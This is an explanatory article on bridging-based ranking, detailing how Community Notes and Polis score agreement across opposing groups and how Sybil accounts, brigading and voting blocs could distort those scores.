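# Bridging-based ranking as a manipulation-resistant way to aggregate contested judgments

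## What is bridging-based ranking, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Bridging-based ranking orders items, such as comments, proposals or fact-checking notes, by how much people who usually disagree endorse them. Where an ordinary vote puts the item with the most support first, a bridging rule gives little credit for support from one side alone and much more for support from both. Its best-known use is Community Notes, which lets volunteers add corrections and context to other people's posts on the social network X (formerly Twitter). Polis, an open-source tool for public consultations, uses a related score to find statements that opposing groups of participants both accept. Researchers have also used the idea to choose written principles for an AI model.

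All these systems have to aggregate many people's judgments when there is no agreed answer to check them against and some of those people have a reason to misreport. Coleman, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in a conversation at that year's TED conference, showed a typical case from Community Notes, which Keith Coleman and Jay Baxter helped to build. A post about Iran reported damage and casualties on the USS Lincoln, with an AI-generated picture. A contributor who has earned the ability to write notes can propose one saying that the picture is AI-generated. The platform then has to decide whether to show the note to everyone, but its raters may include many who want the post believed and many who want it discredited, whatever the picture shows.

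### Why a vote count fails

Suppose 100 people rate three proposed notes. They fall into two camps, and raters in each camp tend to agree with each other and disagree with the other camp. The table shows how many raters in each camp find each note helpful.

| Note | Larger camp (60 raters) | Smaller camp (40 raters) | Total votes | Lower of the two approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 54 (90%) | 4 (10%) | 58 | 10% |
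| Q | 36 (60%) | 20 (50%) | 56 | 50% |
| R | 6 (10%) | 36 (90%) | 42 | 10% |

A vote count puts P first because the larger camp has twenty more members, even though nine in ten members of the smaller camp reject P.

A smaller group can outvote a larger one if it is better organised. Suppose only half of the larger camp votes, splitting as before, while the smaller camp's members all agree to vote. R now gets 39 votes, Q 38 and P 31. This is brigading, in which many people or accounts arrange to vote together to push an item up or down. It need not involve fraud. Every voter in the example is a real person, and those who voted for R may all sincerely like it.

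Fraud makes it even easier. A Sybil account is one of several accounts that one person or organisation secretly controls. If everyone in both camps votes and one supporter of R adds thirty Sybil accounts, R's total rises from 42 to 72 and it wins comfortably.

The simplest bridging rule uses the table's last column. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, an account of a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, calls it max-min agreement. As *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) defines it, each statement *s* gets the lowest rate of agreement that it receives in any group:

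score(*s*) = min over groups *g* of (share of *g* that agrees with *s*)

Q ranks first under this rule, with a score of 50%. Low turnout in the larger camp doesn't change the result as long as the people who vote have similar views to those who don't. Adding thirty Sybil accounts to the smaller camp raises R's approval there from 90% to 94%, but R's score stays at 10%, its approval in the larger camp.

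The fake accounts still do some harm. If all thirty reject Q, its approval in the smaller camp drops from 50% to 29%. Q keeps first place, but a platform that displayed only notes above 40% would now hide it. The example also assumes that the rule assigns the thirty accounts to the camp they serve, but real systems have to infer the camps from behaviour. Polis groups participants by how they vote, while Community Notes places raters along a continuous scale based on their past ratings.

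### Majorities, averages and the middle ground

X tells users in its documentation that "Community Notes doesn't work by majority rules". Majority rule and bridging can differ in both directions. P has a majority but does badly on bridging. A note that 45% of each camp found helpful would easily outrank P on bridging, even though it lacks a majority.

Bridging-based ranking is meant to distinguish notes that have support across camps from notes that only one camp supports, because both kinds can have the same average approval. For example, if two camps are the same size, a note that everyone in one camp supports and everyone in the other rejects has 50% approval, and so does a note that half of each camp supports.

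Bridging rewards "diverse approval", which is approval from people who would normally disagree with the author. They can approve of an item and still disagree with it in substance. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023), the paper that set out the subject as a field of research, lists among the common misunderstandings the idea that bridging means bringing everyone to a homogeneous centre. A compromise halfway between two camps may please neither of them, so looking for the centrist option is a different task. Many items that both camps approve of involve no compromise. For example, one kind of note that does well on X says that a video of a bombing is two years old and comes from another conflict, which is a factual matter with no centrist position.

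Ovadya and Thorburn distinguish bridging from exposure diversity, which means showing people more from the other side. They cite research in which exposure diversity made relations between the sides worse.

They define bridging more broadly than any scoring rule, counting a system as bridging to the extent that it increases mutual understanding and trust across divides. Diverse approval is a proxy for that goal, and they say the evidence for its validity is limited. Puppy videos, for example, win approval from every camp without increasing understanding or trust between them. The narrower, measurable sense of bridging (ranking items by how far groups that usually disagree endorse them) is the one that matters for manipulation, because attackers try to change the score.

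### How the idea developed

Versions of bridging-based ranking existed before the name. YourView, a non-profit discussion site that ran in Australia before the 2013 federal election, gave participants a credibility rating that rose when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments. The best-known use of Polis was in Taiwan, where it was used in public consultations that informed digital policy. Internal Facebook documents from 2020 describe experiments with "diverse positive motifs", patterns of friendly reactions from varied audiences.

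Twitter's version began in late 2019 as a response to problems with fact-checking, which then relied on company moderators or professional media partners. In *The Making of Community Notes*, a November 2024 interview, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues recall three of these problems. Checks often took days, small teams could not cover the volume, and many people did not want a technology or media company deciding what was misleading, so a correct label could still persuade few of the people it was meant for. Crowdsourcing looked like a way to solve the first two problems, but solving the third required notes that people across the political spectrum would find fair.

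The pilot, called Birdwatch, opened on 25 January 2021 with about 500 contributors and did not use bridging. A note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful", counting only the people who chose to rate it. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), the Twitter team's paper on the algorithm, mentions that a note could receive a status after five ratings, so five friends would have been enough if nobody else had rated it. The high threshold also meant that any group supplying a sixth of the ratings could block a note. Wojcik and colleagues acknowledge that outside researchers pointed out that coordinated users could abuse the rule.

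The team had meanwhile committed to publishing both the code and the ratings. Baxter gives this as a reason for dropping simple counts, saying that with everything open, "you can't just naively add up the votes". Baxter doesn't explain why, but presumably it is because many platforms protect their rankings partly through secrecy. With a simple count, anyone who can read the code and download the ratings knows exactly how many more votes a note needs, so an open system needs a rule that is hard to manipulate even for people who know how it works. The team spent a long time on variants of PageRank, Google's method of scoring a web page by the links it gets from other high-scoring pages, and then compared several kinds of algorithm on the pilot's data and some simulated attacks. Bridging did best, though Baxter concedes that this is hard to evaluate.

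The algorithm uses only contributors' ratings of notes. Likes and other activity on Twitter might also have revealed who usually disagrees with whom, but they were left out because those data were not part of the public release. Baxter and colleagues see an advantage in relying on ratings alone. Ratings help decide which notes appear, so contributors who rate against their own views to look like someone else help promote notes they dislike. The staff also gave up the ability to promote or demote individual notes. If the ranking goes wrong, they can change the system or switch it off. The algorithm therefore does work that moderators do elsewhere, and a successful attack on it would do more damage.

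Community Notes uses bridging-based ranking for reasons besides resisting manipulation. Wojcik and colleagues want notes that improve readers' understanding and that a broad cross-section of users find helpful. Twitter's representatives told the journalism institute Poynter (2022) that they wanted the algorithm to avoid bias, pile-ons and abuse. Coleman doubts there is any point in displaying a correct note that its intended readers will dismiss as biased. A drawback of the policy is that few notes are shown. Only about 10% ever appear on posts, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Baxter responds to this kind of criticism by saying that many proposed notes are not good enough to show.

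The name came from outside Twitter, from Aviv Ovadya, then a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center. He was worried that engagement-based ranking, in which a platform promotes whatever it predicts people will click on, share or argue with, rewards anyone who can provoke a quarrel. A February 2022 blog post, the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy* (2022), grew into a full report that May. The report, Ovadya's *Bridging-Based Ranking* (2022), proposed rewarding content that leads to positive interactions across diverse audiences, even on divisive topics, and gave Birdwatch, Polis and Facebook's experiments as early signs of this approach. The report's example has two parties, green and blue. Engagement ranking shows a green user what other greens liked, while bridging puts first the one post that members of both parties liked, even though a green did not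 write it. The example does not involve fake accounts. Ovadya wanted to change what politicians and journalists gain from being divisive, whereas Twitter's engineers needed a rule that would still work once it was public. Wojcik and colleagues describe the two efforts as concurrent.

Birdwatch became Community Notes in 2022, and notes went live for all US users around October and for the rest of the world in December. Meta followed on 7 January 2025, when it announced a notes programme and the end of third-party fact-checking in the United States, according to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. TikTok started a programme called Footnotes and reported tens of thousands of contributors within its first year, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). Google has a similar feature on YouTube. It is hard to know how similar the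 underlying systems are. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) know of only two companies, X and Meta, that have disclosed the bridging algorithm behind their fact-checking notes, and both use the same basic method.

### What "manipulation-resistant" can mean

In its strictest sense, "manipulation-resistant" means strategyproof, so that nobody can gain by reporting a false opinion. Averages fail this test. If nine people report 5 and a tenth wants the result to be 6, the tenth can get it by reporting 15. *Strategyproof Learning* (2021) includes a proof that a rule is strategyproof if it chooses a single number ρ by minimising *f*(ρ) + |ρ − θ|, where θ is one person's report and *f* is a strictly convex function representing everything else the rule takes into account. An honest report then brings the result as close to that person's real preference as any report could,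 because the absolute distance pulls on the result with the same force however far away the report is.

Community Notes is not strategyproof. Selvam and colleagues show that rating a note "Not Helpful" can sometimes raise its score, so a contributor who likes a note may help it by rating it that way. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) models a subtler form of dishonesty, in which raters blend their private judgement with the verdict they expect the platform to reach. The raters in that model don't collude, but they still distort the ratings that the algorithm fits, which shifts its estimates of their viewpoints.

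Even a strategyproof ranking rule could be manipulated by someone with many accounts, because strategyproofness covers only one person making one report. The median of a set of numbers is strategyproof, for example, but anyone who controls more than half of the accounts can set it to any value they like.

In a weaker sense, manipulation-resistant means that an attack takes a lot of effort. The designers of Community Notes mostly have this meaning in mind. Twitter's guide to Birdwatch listed two defences against coordinated manipulation. Contributors needed a unique, verified phone number, which makes each extra account harder to get, and the bridging algorithm meant that people could not simply coordinate to upvote or downvote a note en masse. An attacker needs volume to sway a vote count, but Selvam and colleagues argue that swaying a bridging algorithm takes accounts that appear to disagree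 with one another, and that creating those requires some knowledge of how people on the platform rate. They therefore measure resistance by the effort required to push a note over the threshold for display. This kind of resistance always depends on the attacker's resources, so a level of effort that deters a few annoyed users may not deter a government.

"Manipulation-resistant" can also mean that someone is likely to notice an attack. X runs checks alongside the bridging algorithm, including one for cliques of accounts that rate the same notes together. Its public data also let outsiders look for such patterns, though attackers can study the same data. If people mostly read a post on its first day, detection may come after most of them have seen it.

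The definition of bridging doesn't guarantee any of the three. Ovadya and Thorburn expected adversaries to use fake accounts against bridging systems, and thought these systems might be either more or less vulnerable than existing rankings. In the 2024 interview, Baxter called the Community Notes algorithm "naturally manipulation resistant". *Gaming Consensus*, which Baxter wrote two years later with three Community Notes colleagues and researchers at Stanford, credits bridging algorithms with "some inherent resistance".

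## How does Community Notes measure agreement across camps?

Suppose a contributor proposes a note like the one in the TED example, which says that a picture of the damaged USS Lincoln is AI-generated. The note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings" and doesn't yet appear publicly on the post. Other contributors rate it "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. Each rating fills one cell in a table with a row for every rater and a column for every note. The table covers about 1.5 million raters and 3 million notes, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). Almost all of the table is empty. A typical rater has rated fewer than 1% of the notes, according to *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026).

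Every hour, X fits a statistical model to the table. The model gives the note a score, which largely determines whether the public sees it.

### The model

Community Notes uses matrix factorization, which represents a large table of ratings with a few hidden numbers for each rater and each item. The method became famous through the Netflix Prize, a competition to predict how people would rate films they hadn't yet seen. Community Notes uses the model more to separate the reasons a note got its ratings than to predict ratings, and it keeps mainly one of those reasons.

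The predicted rating that rater *u* gives note *n* is

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is a constant that applies to every rating.
- i_u is the rater's leniency. It is high for someone who rates most notes "Helpful".
- f_u · f_n is the rater position multiplied by the note slant. If a note has a slant of 0.6, this term adds 0.3 to the predicted rating of someone at position 0.5 and takes 0.3 off for someone at −0.5.
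- i_n is the bridging score, the part of the note's support that leniency and shared position do not explain.

A "Helpful" rating does little to raise a note's bridging score if it comes from someone who rates nearly every note helpful, or every note with the same slant, because those habits already predict the rating.

X's computers look for the values that minimise

Σ (r_un − r̂_un)² + λ_i (μ² + Σ i_u² + Σ i_n²) + λ_f (Σ f_u² + Σ f_n²)

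The first sum runs over all the ratings and measures how badly the model predicts them. The others run over raters and notes, and penalise large hidden numbers. The penalty weights are λ_i = 0.15 for the intercepts (μ, leniency and bridging score) and λ_f = 0.03 for positions and slants. X's code also rescales these penalties, which matters for notes with few ratings. Fitting the model means finding about 9 million values, two for each rater and two for each note. The algorithm starts from rough guesses and makes many small adjustments, each of which reduces the total.

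The penalties keep the model from drawing strong conclusions from little evidence. Goyal and colleagues note that each penalty is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any ratings, that the number it applies to is probably near zero. The model therefore treats a new rater as neutral until they have rated enough notes to suggest otherwise.

### Where rater positions come from

The model uses only the ratings, with no labels for which camp a rater belongs to. Baxter and colleagues stress that it has no built-in political axis.

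Meta's user page *Community Notes* illustrates the idea with three people who watch the same sports videos. Alex and Harshita rate five notes on football videos "Helpful", and Maria rates all five "Not Helpful". When all three later find a new football note helpful, Maria's approval is more informative than Harshita's, because Harshita usually agrees with Alex.

In practice, five ratings would not be enough to determine Maria's position, since she might just be a harsh rater. The model can separate leniency from position only once Maria has also liked notes that Alex and Harshita rejected, because no single level of harshness can explain both patterns. It can fit both by putting Maria on one side of zero and the other two on the opposite side, and giving the notes matching slants. Across millions of ratings, the model finds the single line of disagreement that best accounts for who agrees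 with whom.

The signs are arbitrary. Flipping the sign of every position and every slant would leave all the products the same, so a positive position is not defined as left or right.

In practice, the axis tends to be political. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings and compared the results with separate data on ideology in 13 countries. They found that the algorithm captures the main polarising divide.

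A single axis is a strong simplification, which Selvam and colleagues attribute to practical reasons. Goyal and colleagues offer two arguments for it. One dimension explains over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes in the US Congress, and extra dimensions might mostly fit noise because there are so few ratings per person. The first argument is about legislators under party discipline, so it applies only loosely to volunteers worldwide rating notes on every subject.

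### Fitting a line to a note's ratings

The whole fit is hard to picture, but the part that scores a single note is simple. Hold the raters' numbers fixed. For each rating of the note, subtract μ and the rater's leniency, which leaves the amount by which this person liked the note more than they usually like notes. Plot that amount against the rater's position. The model predicts

r_un − μ − i_u ≈ i_n + f_n · f_u

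which is the equation of a straight line. Its slope is the note slant, and its height at position zero is the bridging score.

Suppose 50 people rate each of two notes, S and T. Forty of them are at position 0.5 and ten at −0.5, and μ plus leniency is 0.2 for everyone. Subtracting 0.2 from each rating leaves 0.8 for "Helpful" (1) and −0.2 for "Not Helpful" (0).

| Note | "Helpful" from the 40 raters at 0.5 | "Helpful" from the 10 raters at −0.5 | Total "Helpful" | Bridging score | Note slant |
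|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| T | 32 | 8 | 40 | 0.48 | 0.13 |

A vote count would rate S and T equally, at 80%. Without the penalties, the line for S rises from −0.2 on the left to 0.8 on the right, with a slope of 1 and a height of 0.3 at zero on the horizontal axis. The line for T is flat at 0.6, because four in five raters on each side liked it. The penalties pull both lines towards zero, which gives the figures in the table.

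These figures use the penalties at the scale that X applies to a note. Laprevotte calculates that the current code in effect multiplies the 0.15 by the average number of ratings per note, about 60, giving a weight of about 8.97. The table assumes the same scaling for the slant, with a weight a fifth as large.

The bridging score estimates how a neutral rater, at position zero, would respond. No rater in the example is at that position, so the model interpolates between the two camps. This makes the bridging score easier to score well on than the max-min rule, under which S would score 0% because no one in the smaller camp approved of it.

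### The conditions for display

A note qualifies for the status "Currently Rated Helpful", which puts it on the post, if its bridging score is at least 0.40 and its slant is between −0.5 and 0.5. T meets both conditions and S meets neither.

The slant condition excludes some notes that would pass on score alone. If there were thousands of the same kinds of raters, the penalties would hardly matter. A note that everyone on the right and 30% of those on the left found helpful would then get a score of 0.45, which is high enough, but its slant of 0.7 would rule it out.

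At the other end, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that notes scoring −0.08 or less get the status "Currently Rated Not Helpful". Notes that score in between stay at "Needs More Ratings". Of the 1.85 million notes in Selvam and colleagues' data, 88% had that status, 8% were rated helpful and 4% were rated not helpful.

X penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as positions and slants because it wants the bridging score to be a clean measure of helpfulness. When two explanations fit the ratings about equally well, the fitting procedure selects the one with the smaller penalty. Ambiguous support is therefore attributed to shared position rather than helpfulness, which Laprevotte calls an attribution assumption.

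The assumption lowers the scores of both S and T. If the slope carried the same penalty as the height, S would score 0.37 instead of 0.28, not far below the threshold. T's support is equally strong on both sides, but most of its raters are on the right, so the model can attribute some of their approval to their position and gives T a slant of 0.13. With no slant, T would score 0.51.

### Why a good note can need more ratings

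The intercept penalty also makes the score depend on how many people have rated the note. Call what is left of each rating after subtracting μ, leniency and shared position its residual, and let r̄ be the average residual over *k* ratings. The best bridging score minimises the squared distance to the residuals plus 8.97 · i_n². Setting the derivative to zero gives

i_n = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

Laprevotte compares this to starting every note with about nine "ghost ratings" of zero helpfulness, which real ratings then have to outweigh. A ghost rating has a residual of zero, meaning that the rater likes the note exactly as much as the rest of the model predicts, which is milder than rating it "Not Helpful".

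At a mean residual of 0.6, a note with ten ratings scores about 0.32 and fails. With twenty ratings it scores about 0.41 and passes, even though the raters' opinion of it is the same.

| Mean residual | Score after 10 ratings | Score after 20 | Score after 50 | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 72 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 18 |
| 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 9 |

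A note with a mean residual of 0.40 or less cannot reach the threshold, however many people rate it. A note just above that level needs many ratings, so one that people like moderately needs several times as many as one they love.

The penalty requires a note to collect more than a handful of ratings, because a handful could be a fluke or come from a few friends. But the extra ratings often never arrive. Laprevotte rebuilt the core model and looked at 529,847 notes that were stuck at "Needs More Ratings" and failed only on the bridging score. About a third of them, 178,783, had a mean residual high enough to pass eventually if further ratings resembled the ones they already had. Of those at least 180 days old, 44% had received no ratings after their first day from contributors whose ratings count, and 69% had received none after the third. For many of these notes, "Needs More Ratings" is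 in effect a rejection, though the exact shares are uncertain because the rebuilt model only approximates the real one.

### What X adds to the core model

X uses other checks alongside the model and changes them often. For example, its public log records changes to the ranking system on 17 and 18 March 2025. The most detailed accounts of several checks date from 2024 and early 2025, but papers from 2026 confirm that most of these checks are still in use.

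Some contributors' ratings do not count in the final score. X runs the core model twice and filters raters by helpfulness between the runs. The filter is meant to keep people who are good at recognising notes that appeal across viewpoints. In the 2024 version of the rules, X required at least ten ratings and a rater helpfulness score of at least 0.66. This makes it harder for a new account to influence the final score, but X is then assessing raters partly against the system's own earlier results.

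Community Notes also runs more than one copy of the model. Documentation from March 2025 describes a Core model for countries where the programme is well established, an Expansion model for newer ones, and Topic models for particular subjects (X, 2025). They all apply the same equations to different subsets of the data. The Topic models omit the rater filter because they have fewer ratings, and the filter tended to remove too many of them.

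A note that reaches 0.40 can still fail for other reasons. Raters can attach tags to explain their ratings. If the "Incorrect" tag is unusually common among raters who the model predicts are unlikely to use it on that note, X raises the note's threshold or blocks the note.

X also sets minimums for a note's "Helpful" ratings minus its "Not Helpful" ratings. The score and the slant limit are mainly what require support from both sides, but they don't guarantee it. Laprevotte found that 2.2% of the notes X published had fewer than three ratings from one side of the axis. X's documentation is more explicit about rejection. Under one rule, a note gets "Not Helpful" status if at least three raters on each side have rated it, its average helpfulness is 0.4 or less on each side, and the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or less.

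Community Notes also checks for raters whose ratings are suspiciously correlated. X said in a statement quoted by Social Media Today that when the algorithm finds "anomalous correlations in ratings", it stops those ratings from helping notes achieve helpful status. Social Media Today itself explains that coordinated ratings then count as if they all came from one user, which would be a milder measure. X's statement covers attempts to promote a note but does not mention attempts to suppress one. Selvam and colleagues list "co-rater clique detection" among the production safeguards in 2026. X also requests ratings from randomly chosen contributors, which are called population-sampled ratings.

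The largest recent addition is the Gaussian scorer, a second learned model that went into production on 10 November 2025. It can publish notes with fewer ratings after the core model has evaluated them first. Partly because of such additions, X now displays some notes that don't meet the 0.40 and 0.5 limits. When Laprevotte ran the notes X had published between November 2025 and August 2026 through the rebuilt core model, only 59% met both limits. Some of the others missed them because of errors in the reconstruction, which passes 78% of the notes that the real core model approved.

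After the USS Lincoln note has cleared all this, X still holds it back to collect more ratings, so that notes don't repeatedly appear and disappear. In March 2025, X set the delay at between 30 and 180 minutes. Laprevotte, writing in 2026, gives X's stated bounds as 30 and 60 minutes, so X seems to have shortened the maximum wait. A separate model predicts which notes are likely to lose their helpful status, and those wait longer. Its inputs include how ratings divide between the two sides and the middle, whether they arrived in a burst, and how other notes on the same post have fared. The model can only delay a note, because the matrix factorization still determines the final status.

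After that the note is public, but its status can still change as more ratings come in. X permanently locks the status two weeks after the contributor wrote the note.

### What Meta has disclosed

Outsiders can check much of this, since X publishes the ratings with a delay of only 48 hours. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes using X's official code to run only the first phase of the algorithm on every rating up to 5 May 2026. Skipping the later phases kept the computation under 24 hours.

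Meta uses the same basic method as X but has disclosed much less about it. Laprevotte describes Meta's version as closed-source, and its thresholds, penalties and additional checks are not public. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) uses X's algorithm for its simulations because Meta doesn't provide access to its data or algorithm.

Meta's policy page, *Community Notes*, last updated on 9 September 2026, states that the system uses only contributors' rating histories and that contributors must submit ten ratings before theirs count. They can choose only "helpful" or "not helpful", and they cannot change or withdraw a rating. Meta locks a note's status two weeks after the note is published, whereas X locks it two weeks after the note is created.

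Meta also lets a post's author challenge a note by requesting an additional review. Different contributors then rate the note, and Meta takes it down if they agree that it is unhelpful. The sections on scoring and display in X's published note-ranking rules include no such step.

Meta's programme is fully running only in the United States. Meta has begun testing it in 16 Latin American countries but has not yet published any notes there. Laprevotte reports that Meta publishes about 6% of proposed notes, a smaller share than X does.

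## How does Polis measure it, and how could organised voters distort it?

Polis sorts participants into separate opinion groups, whereas Community Notes places raters along a line. Polis then looks for statements that every group tends to accept. It forms the groups from the votes, so organised voters can influence both how much support a statement has and which groups that support must come from.

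A convener, such as a ministry or a city council, opens a Polis "conversation" with a question and usually some seed statements. Participants see one short statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can't reply to a statement, but they can submit their own. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 conversations with complete voting records. The medians were 332 participants, 128 statements and about 32 votes per participant, so most of the vote table is usually empty.

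### From votes to opinion groups

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the developers' own paper, describes the procedure. Polis records an agree vote as +1, a disagree as −1 and a pass as 0. It leaves out anyone with fewer than seven votes, a cutoff the developers call somewhat arbitrary. It then replaces each missing vote with the average vote on that statement. If 30 people agreed, 10 disagreed and 10 passed, everyone who hasn't voted on the statement gets 0.4.

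With 128 statements, each participant's votes place them at a point in a 128-dimensional space. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces this space to a two-dimensional map. The first axis is the direction along which votes vary most, and the second is the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation. People who vote alike land close together on the map.

The filled-in averages pull people with few votes towards the centre of the map. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(C/C_p), where C is the number of statements and C_p is the number that person has voted on. For someone who has voted on seven of 128 statements, the factor is about 4.3, so an account can land far from the centre with only a few votes. Small and colleagues concede that the correction is "somewhat ad hoc" and may be too strong early in a conversation.

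K-means clustering then divides the map into k groups. It assigns each person to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats. Polis tries between two and five groups and keeps the number with the best silhouette coefficient, which measures how much closer people are to their own group than to the others. A new number must score best four times in a row before Polis adopts it, which stops the display from changing constantly.

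### The score and a worked example

Once it has the groups, Polis computes each statement's group-aware consensus:

score(*s*) = product over groups *g* of (A_g + 1) / (N_g + 2)

A_g is the number of people in the group who agreed with the statement, and N_g is the number who voted on it. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement. The added 1 and 2 give a group that hasn't voted yet an approval rate of one half. The filled-in averages affect only the map. *Group Informed Consensus*, a page in the Polis documentation published by the non-profit Computational Democracy Project, gives the same formula under a slightly different name.

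Suppose 80 of 100 people in one group and 60 of 100 in another agree with a statement. The table shows how the statement's score changes when organised voters join.

| Who joins | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 81/102 × 61/102 | 0.47 |
| 100 supporters, in the first group | 181/202 × 61/102 | 0.54 |
| 20 opponents, absorbed into the second group | 81/102 × 61/122 | 0.40 |
| 20 opponents, clustered as their own group | 81/102 × 61/102 × 1/22 | 0.02 |

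The twenty opponents would lower the statement's overall approval only from 70% to 64%. Halving the score takes about 100 opponents if the second group absorbs them, but five are enough to cut it to 0.07 if they form their own group.

The twenty can also influence which statement wins instead. A statement that half of each original group supports scores 0.25. If the twenty all agree with it, its score drops only to 0.24, and it easily outranks the more popular statement.

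This veto is intentional. The Computational Democracy Project designed the score to counter the tyranny of the majority, and its documentation states that one small, united group can keep a statement from scoring highly even if everyone else supports it. *The Structure of Bridging*, by Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, cites work in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, which argues that large, cohesive groups should be able to veto proposals. But twenty people who sincerely share a view can cast exactly the same votes as twenty accounts controlled by one person, and the formula then gives both the same veto.

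### How a bloc becomes a group

Whether the opponents form their own group depends on how they vote on the other statements. For example, two camps might disagree about ten statements and both accept ten others. If the twenty opponents vote like the second camp on all but one target statement, they differ from it on one statement in twenty. Ordinary variation among the camp's members would probably hide this difference, and k-means would put the opponents in that camp's group.

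Now suppose they side with the second camp on the ten divisive statements but reject all ten shared ones. They are then as far from the second camp as the first camp is, so they form a third clump on the map. K-means is likely to treat that clump as a group, and its votes lower the scores of all ten shared statements. A bloc can therefore gain a veto by voting consistently and unusually, while a real minority whose members agree only loosely may never get one.

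Conveners can choose to show participants a live map of the groups. The map would also let the organisers of a voting bloc see whether the bloc had formed a group, and change its votes if it hadn't.

Organised voters need more disguise to promote a statement than to block one. Suppose 80 of 100 people in the first group agree with a statement, but only 10 of 100 in the second. Fifty extra supporters in the first group would barely raise its score, from 0.086 to 0.093. Fifty supporters who vote like the second group on other statements, and so get placed in it, would fabricate agreement between the groups and raise the score to 0.32. This takes the fewest accounts in small groups, where each extra supporter changes the approval rate most.

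### The choice of groups

Even without an attack, the boundaries between groups are often unclear. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group*, part of the Polis documentation, says there is no one "right way" to detect the groups. Elsewhere, the documentation warns that the score can vary significantly with the groups chosen.

Blair and colleagues applied the Polis method to approval votes that 2,836 people cast on the 12 candidates in France's 2007 presidential election. Of these voters, 47% approved of François Bayrou, a centrist with supporters from across the spectrum. Polis's score ranked him 11th because of where the clustering happened to draw the boundaries.

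They also deleted votes, either at random or by simulating how Polis chooses what to show people, and checked whether the ranking stayed the same. Polis's ranking deteriorated once fewer than half the votes remained. With the simulated selection and very few votes, it was negatively correlated with the ranking from the full data. The test may overstate the problem for real Polis conversations, even though the median Polis dataset they looked at has only 15.5% of its possible votes. A voter who has answered 15% of a 12-candidate ballot has cast about two votes, and Polis excludes anyone with fewer than seven. If the trials applied that rule, hardly anyone was left to cluster, whereas real participants typically cast enough votes to be included.

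Each time Polis updates its groups, it starts from the previous ones. When Gelauff recomputed the groups from the final votes alone, the number of groups matched what Polis had reported in only 70 of 112 conversations. In most of the others, the recomputation found more groups. Neither count is necessarily right, but the difference means that the timing of votes can affect the result. A bloc that arrives early might therefore have more influence than the same bloc arriving late, although nobody seems to have tested this.

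Blair and colleagues propose a score that avoids fixed groups. For each pair of people who approve a statement, it takes the share of all statements on which the two differ, and it adds these up:

score(*s*) = (1/n²) × sum over pairs *i*, *j* who approve *s* of d_ij

Here *n* is the number of participants and d_ij is the pair's rate of disagreement. Adding twenty opponents to the 200 people in the example multiplies the score by (200/220)², or 0.83, wherever the opponents are on the map. The bloc can no longer veto a statement, but neither can a real minority. Fake agreement could also inflate the new score, since two accounts that vote in opposite ways on everything else would add the most by approving the same statement.

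### What people get to see

Most participants in a large conversation see only some of the statements. Polis chooses the next one at random, with a higher chance for statements that have a higher weight:

weight = [a · (1 − p) · (1 + E) · (1 + 8 · 2^(−S/5))]²

Here a and p are the rates at which people agree and pass, smoothed as before. E measures how far the statement separates participants on the map, and S is the number of votes so far. The last term favours new statements.

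Gelauff points out that the formula treats agreement and disagreement very differently. With E held constant, a statement with ten agree votes gets 121 times the weight of one with ten disagree votes. Passes lower a statement's weight even more than disagree votes do. By the same formula, a statement whose first five voters all pass has 1/36 of the weight it would have if they had all disagreed, and 1/1,296 of the weight it would have if they had all agreed. A few early participants could therefore prevent most later participants from seeing a statement, without having to outvote anyone.

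Polis began using these weights in January 2018. Before then, and again from March 2025 to July 2026 because of a bug, every statement had the same chance of being shown next. Participants can't choose which statement they see next, which gives some protection against brigading. Organisers can't send supporters straight to one statement, as they could to a post, so supporters have to keep voting until it comes up.

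Flooding a conversation with near-duplicates gets around part of this. Polis favours new statements when choosing what to show, and Gelauff estimates that a statement with no votes is about ten times as likely to come up as an evenly divided one with twenty. The duplicates use up other participants' time and also affect the map. If a bloc submits nine rewordings of one demand, the disagreement about it fills ten columns of the table, so PCA gives it more weight. A side issue could then become the division that defines the groups. Pairwise scores like the one Blair and colleagues propose share this weakness because they count every statement equally.

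Duplicate statements are common even without malice, and removing them is largely up to moderators. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* explains that conveners can approve or reject each statement, and that under the strict setting nobody else sees a statement until the convener approves it. This is a strong defence against flooding, but it lets the convener decide which opinions people can vote on. Small and colleagues write that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators".

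### Taiwan's Uber consultation

The best-documented case is vTaiwan, a public consultation that volunteers from the civic technology community g0v built with Taiwan's government. In summer 2015 it asked whether UberX, which let drivers carry passengers in private cars, should follow the same laws as taxis. According to the instructions on vTaiwan's *UberX 自用車載客* page, the system was not meant for counting heads, and many people with the same opinion would appear as a single point. That is a fair description of the aim, but people at a single point can still become a group with a veto.

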